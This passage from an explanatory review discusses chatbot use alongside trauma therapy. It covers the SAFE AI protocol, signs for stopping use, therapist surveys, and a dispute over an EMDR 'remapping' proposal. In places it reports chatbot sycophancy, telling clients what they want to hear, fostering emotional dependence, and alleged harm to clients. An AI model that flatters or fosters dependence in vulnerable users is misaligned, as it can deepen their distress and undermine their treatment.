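Refoua and colleagues also summarise a protocol called SAFE AI, which several of them helped to develop. The therapist first screens out clients with active psychosis or severe dissociation, and makes clear that the AI is a tool. During the session, the therapist mediates everything the AI produces and corrects its mistakes. Afterwards, therapist and client discuss how it affected them. Most of this protection comes from the therapist being in the room, so the protocol gives little support to a client using a chatbot alone at home. Based on the protocol, a reasonable first step is for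 therapist and client to try the planned task together in a session and see what the chatbot does.

The therapist and client should also agree on signs that mean she should stop and get in touch.

| Sign | What it might look like | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Dissociation | She loses track of time during a chat, or the room feels unreal afterwards | Refoua and colleagues screen out severe dissociation beforehand; stopping when it appears is judgement |
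| Rising distress | Chats leave her more upset, and she still feels worse the next day | Brenner and colleagues advise watching for deterioration; the next-day rule is judgement |
| Compulsive checking | She repeats a question and can't drive until she has an answer | Torous describes this cycle in OCD; applying it to PTSD is judgement |
| New certainty about unremembered events | She is now sure of something she couldn't remember in the spring | Judgement, based on experiments with suggestion |

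Distress is the hardest of these to interpret, because exposure is supposed to cause some. If she is upset after a practice drive but calmer by evening, the treatment may be working. There is much less reason to continue if she asks the chatbot why she survived and her passenger didn't, then is upset and sleeps badly for three nights.

Stopping need not mean a permanent ban. Brenner and colleagues suggest that some clients might taper their use or move to other support, which matters for someone who has nobody else to talk to at night. The last sign in the table, a client's new certainty about a past event, calls for particular care. The therapist can ask her to stop discussing that period of her life with the chatbot, and record what she remembered before. Her certainty doesn't prove that the event happened or that the chatbot invented it.

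### Where therapists draw the line

Kuang and colleagues interviewed 18 US psychotherapists between January and May 2025. The therapists' trust in AI depended less on how good it was than on whether they felt in control, which the researchers call the "hand on the wheel" rule. One therapist trusted a note-taking product because he could delete the transcripts, and said he would stop trusting it if the company made deletion a premium feature.

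The interviewees were comfortable using AI for worksheets, brainstorming and other tasks where errors would be easy to fix, but were wary of using it for clinical reasoning. One said she relied on people, not ChatGPT, to work out what was wrong with her clients. Kuang and colleagues conclude that therapists draw firm boundaries around formulation and diagnosis, but the uses they report don't fully fit that conclusion. Three of the 18 had used AI to help formulate treatment plans, and one therapist described asking for three paragraphs of case conceptualisation for a client with anxiety. That request seems to have been generic, with no real client's history in it. These therapists may therefore have drawn the line between general ideas and a particular person, which is a more practical distinction than one between paperwork and clinical thinking.

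The therapists had mixed views of clients using chatbots on their own. One asked clients how ChatGPT had reached its conclusion, and they answered by describing their symptoms, which gave the session a starting point. Another said ChatGPT had advised a client to apologise to his roommate after an argument. She thought he might have been angry with her if she had given the same advice, whereas there was little point in being angry with a computer.

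That is an advantage when the chatbot's challenge is right. But half of the interviewees worried that clients would become too absorbed in AI advice, and one feared a loop in which people hear what they want to hear. The evidence on sycophancy suggests a therapist shouldn't count on a chatbot to tell a client to apologise. In trauma therapy, telling a client to apologise could also be bad advice if the other person has been hurting her.

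The interviewees had volunteered, and 14 of the 18 had ten years' experience or less. In *Generative artificial intelligence in psychotherapy*, Blease, Hagström and colleagues (2026) analysed a much larger set of opinions, taken from comments in the 30-country survey. Of its 766 respondents, 354 left a substantive comment. They tended to be older than those who didn't (median age 51, against 44) but were about as likely to have used AI in their practice.

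Most survey respondents accepted AI for documents and educational material but rejected it in the therapeutic encounter itself. A smaller group used it as a sounding board for formulations, with anonymised material and alongside human supervision. Some respondents reported harm to clients, including delays in seeking help and one hospital admission that a respondent attributed partly to reliance on AI. Nobody checked these reports, and the survey didn't ask specifically about trauma therapy.

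In the same survey's tick-box answers, treatment planning was the most common clinical purpose among AI users, yet respondents rarely mentioned it in their comments. Blease and colleagues suggest that it may feel too borderline to admit openly. Or respondents, who were asked for only one or two brief comments, may have used them to give opinions instead of listing what they did. Either way, therapists' stated limits are an unreliable guide to their practice.

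Blease and colleagues also suspect that the boundary is partly a matter of self-interest, since therapists have an obvious stake in believing that nobody can replace them. They criticise respondents for rarely asking what the alternative to a chatbot would be, which for many people is no help at all. That is a fair criticism of a general case against chatbots, but it has less force for someone already in trauma therapy, because her alternative is the same therapy without the chatbot. Charlotte Blease isn't neutral either, since she has written a book about how AI could save lives.

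### A dispute in trauma practice

Trauma specialists disagree about how much a chatbot should be involved in the treatment itself. The most ambitious proposal is in *Potential uses of AI in EMDR practice*, an article in the EMDR Association UK's quarterly by a therapist who works mainly with complex trauma. It addresses the familiar problem of a client who leaves a session feeling safe but panics a few hours later, when the therapist is no longer there and the grounding exercises don't help.

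EMDR therapists often prepare such clients by having them imagine a compassionate, protective figure. In the proposal, therapist and client instead create the figure in a chatbot such as ChatGPT and set its tone and boundaries together. The client can then have conversations with it between sessions. The author hopes that clients with insecure attachments will gradually internalize a sense of safety.

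The second part of the proposal goes much further by having the client return with the AI figure to early periods of her life and "remap" them, rehearsing a different outcome in which someone protects her. In the article's example, she wakes in a warm cottage with her protector beside her, telling her she is safe and not alone. The author says this works best in private at home. The client then brings key moments back to therapy, where the therapist reinforces them with side-to-side stimulation. The figure might also accompany her during phase 4 of EMDR, when she processes the traumatic memory itself.

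The article presents no outcome data and describes its ideas as conceptual. Some of its evidence is also doubtful. It cites a 2018 experiment by Ho and colleagues as evidence that people often disclose more openly to conversational AI than to humans, but Hudon and colleagues describe the same experiment as finding broadly similar effects whether participants believed they were talking to a chatbot or a person.

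The author acknowledges that chatbots tend to agree with users, that clients with unmet attachment needs may become attached to the figure, and that nobody can fully prevent over-reliance. The author excludes clients in crisis, those with psychosis or severe dissociation, and anyone with little access to human follow-up. Yet the author recommends the method especially for people with complex trauma and attachment difficulties, who by the article's own account are among the most likely to become dependent.

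Remapping could also lead a client to confuse imagination with memory, a risk the article doesn't discuss. Imagining a better ending is an established technique in trauma therapy, and it can help when the client knows what happened and knows that the new ending is imaginary. The risk is greater with preverbal memories, for which the article also proposes using remapping, because adults can't normally recall events from that age as a story. The chatbot would have to help supply the scene, and the client would rehearse it repeatedly without the therapist present. Using a protective figure to calm down after a session is much easier to defend, provided that the therapist has tried it with the client first and the client doesn't use it to escape exposure homework.

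By contrast, PTSD Resolution, a British charity that offers free therapy to veterans, reservists and their families, warns in its *FAQs* against a "blended approach" of therapy plus AI. It argues that a chatbot's advice may conflict with the therapist's and undermine treatment, that clients often hide their chatbot use, and that chatbots foster dependency. It also thinks veterans with technical backgrounds may be especially inclined to trust an algorithm over a person. But it accepts that AI may have a limited role in basic education or support between sessions.

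The evidence for these points is uneven. Surveys support the point about hidden use. The charity gives no evidence that conflicting advice has harmed anyone's treatment, although the simulated exposure sessions show how a conflict could arise. On dependency, it cites a study of nearly 1,000 ChatGPT users in which heavier use was associated with more loneliness and emotional dependence, but this correlation can't show which came first. The charity gives no evidence for the claim about technical backgrounds, and in the antidepressant experiment by Jacobs and colleagues, the clinicians most familiar with machine learning followed the machine-learning recommendations least.

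PTSD Resolution also has a service to promote. It recommends its own therapists as the alternative to AI and reports that 66% of its PTSD clients recover, in an average of six sessions. That figure doesn't show whether those clients would have done better or worse if they had also used a chatbot. The EMDR author has a different kind of interest, having developed the ideas through long personal use of generative AI as a clinical support tool. People who have put that much work into a method tend to see its promise.

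Refoua and colleagues cite a review, which some of them co-wrote, that found AI good at helping people turn fragmented experiences into a coherent account. They also warn that trauma survivors may feel abandoned again when they realise that the AI can't truly witness their pain. However, the study they cite on abandonment reviewed torture survivors' experiences of ordinary medical care, not chatbots.

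The two sides agree more about support between sessions than their language suggests. Both would allow some of it, and neither wants AI to replace the therapist. They disagree about whether a chatbot should help a client form attachments and revisit her memories. A trial could compare EMDR preparation that uses an imagined figure with preparation that uses a chatbot figure, measuring dissociation, dependence and how many clients go on to process the trauma. Until someone runs that trial, a therapist who assigns remapping as homework is trying an untested treatment on a client who may find it hard to say that it is making her worse.
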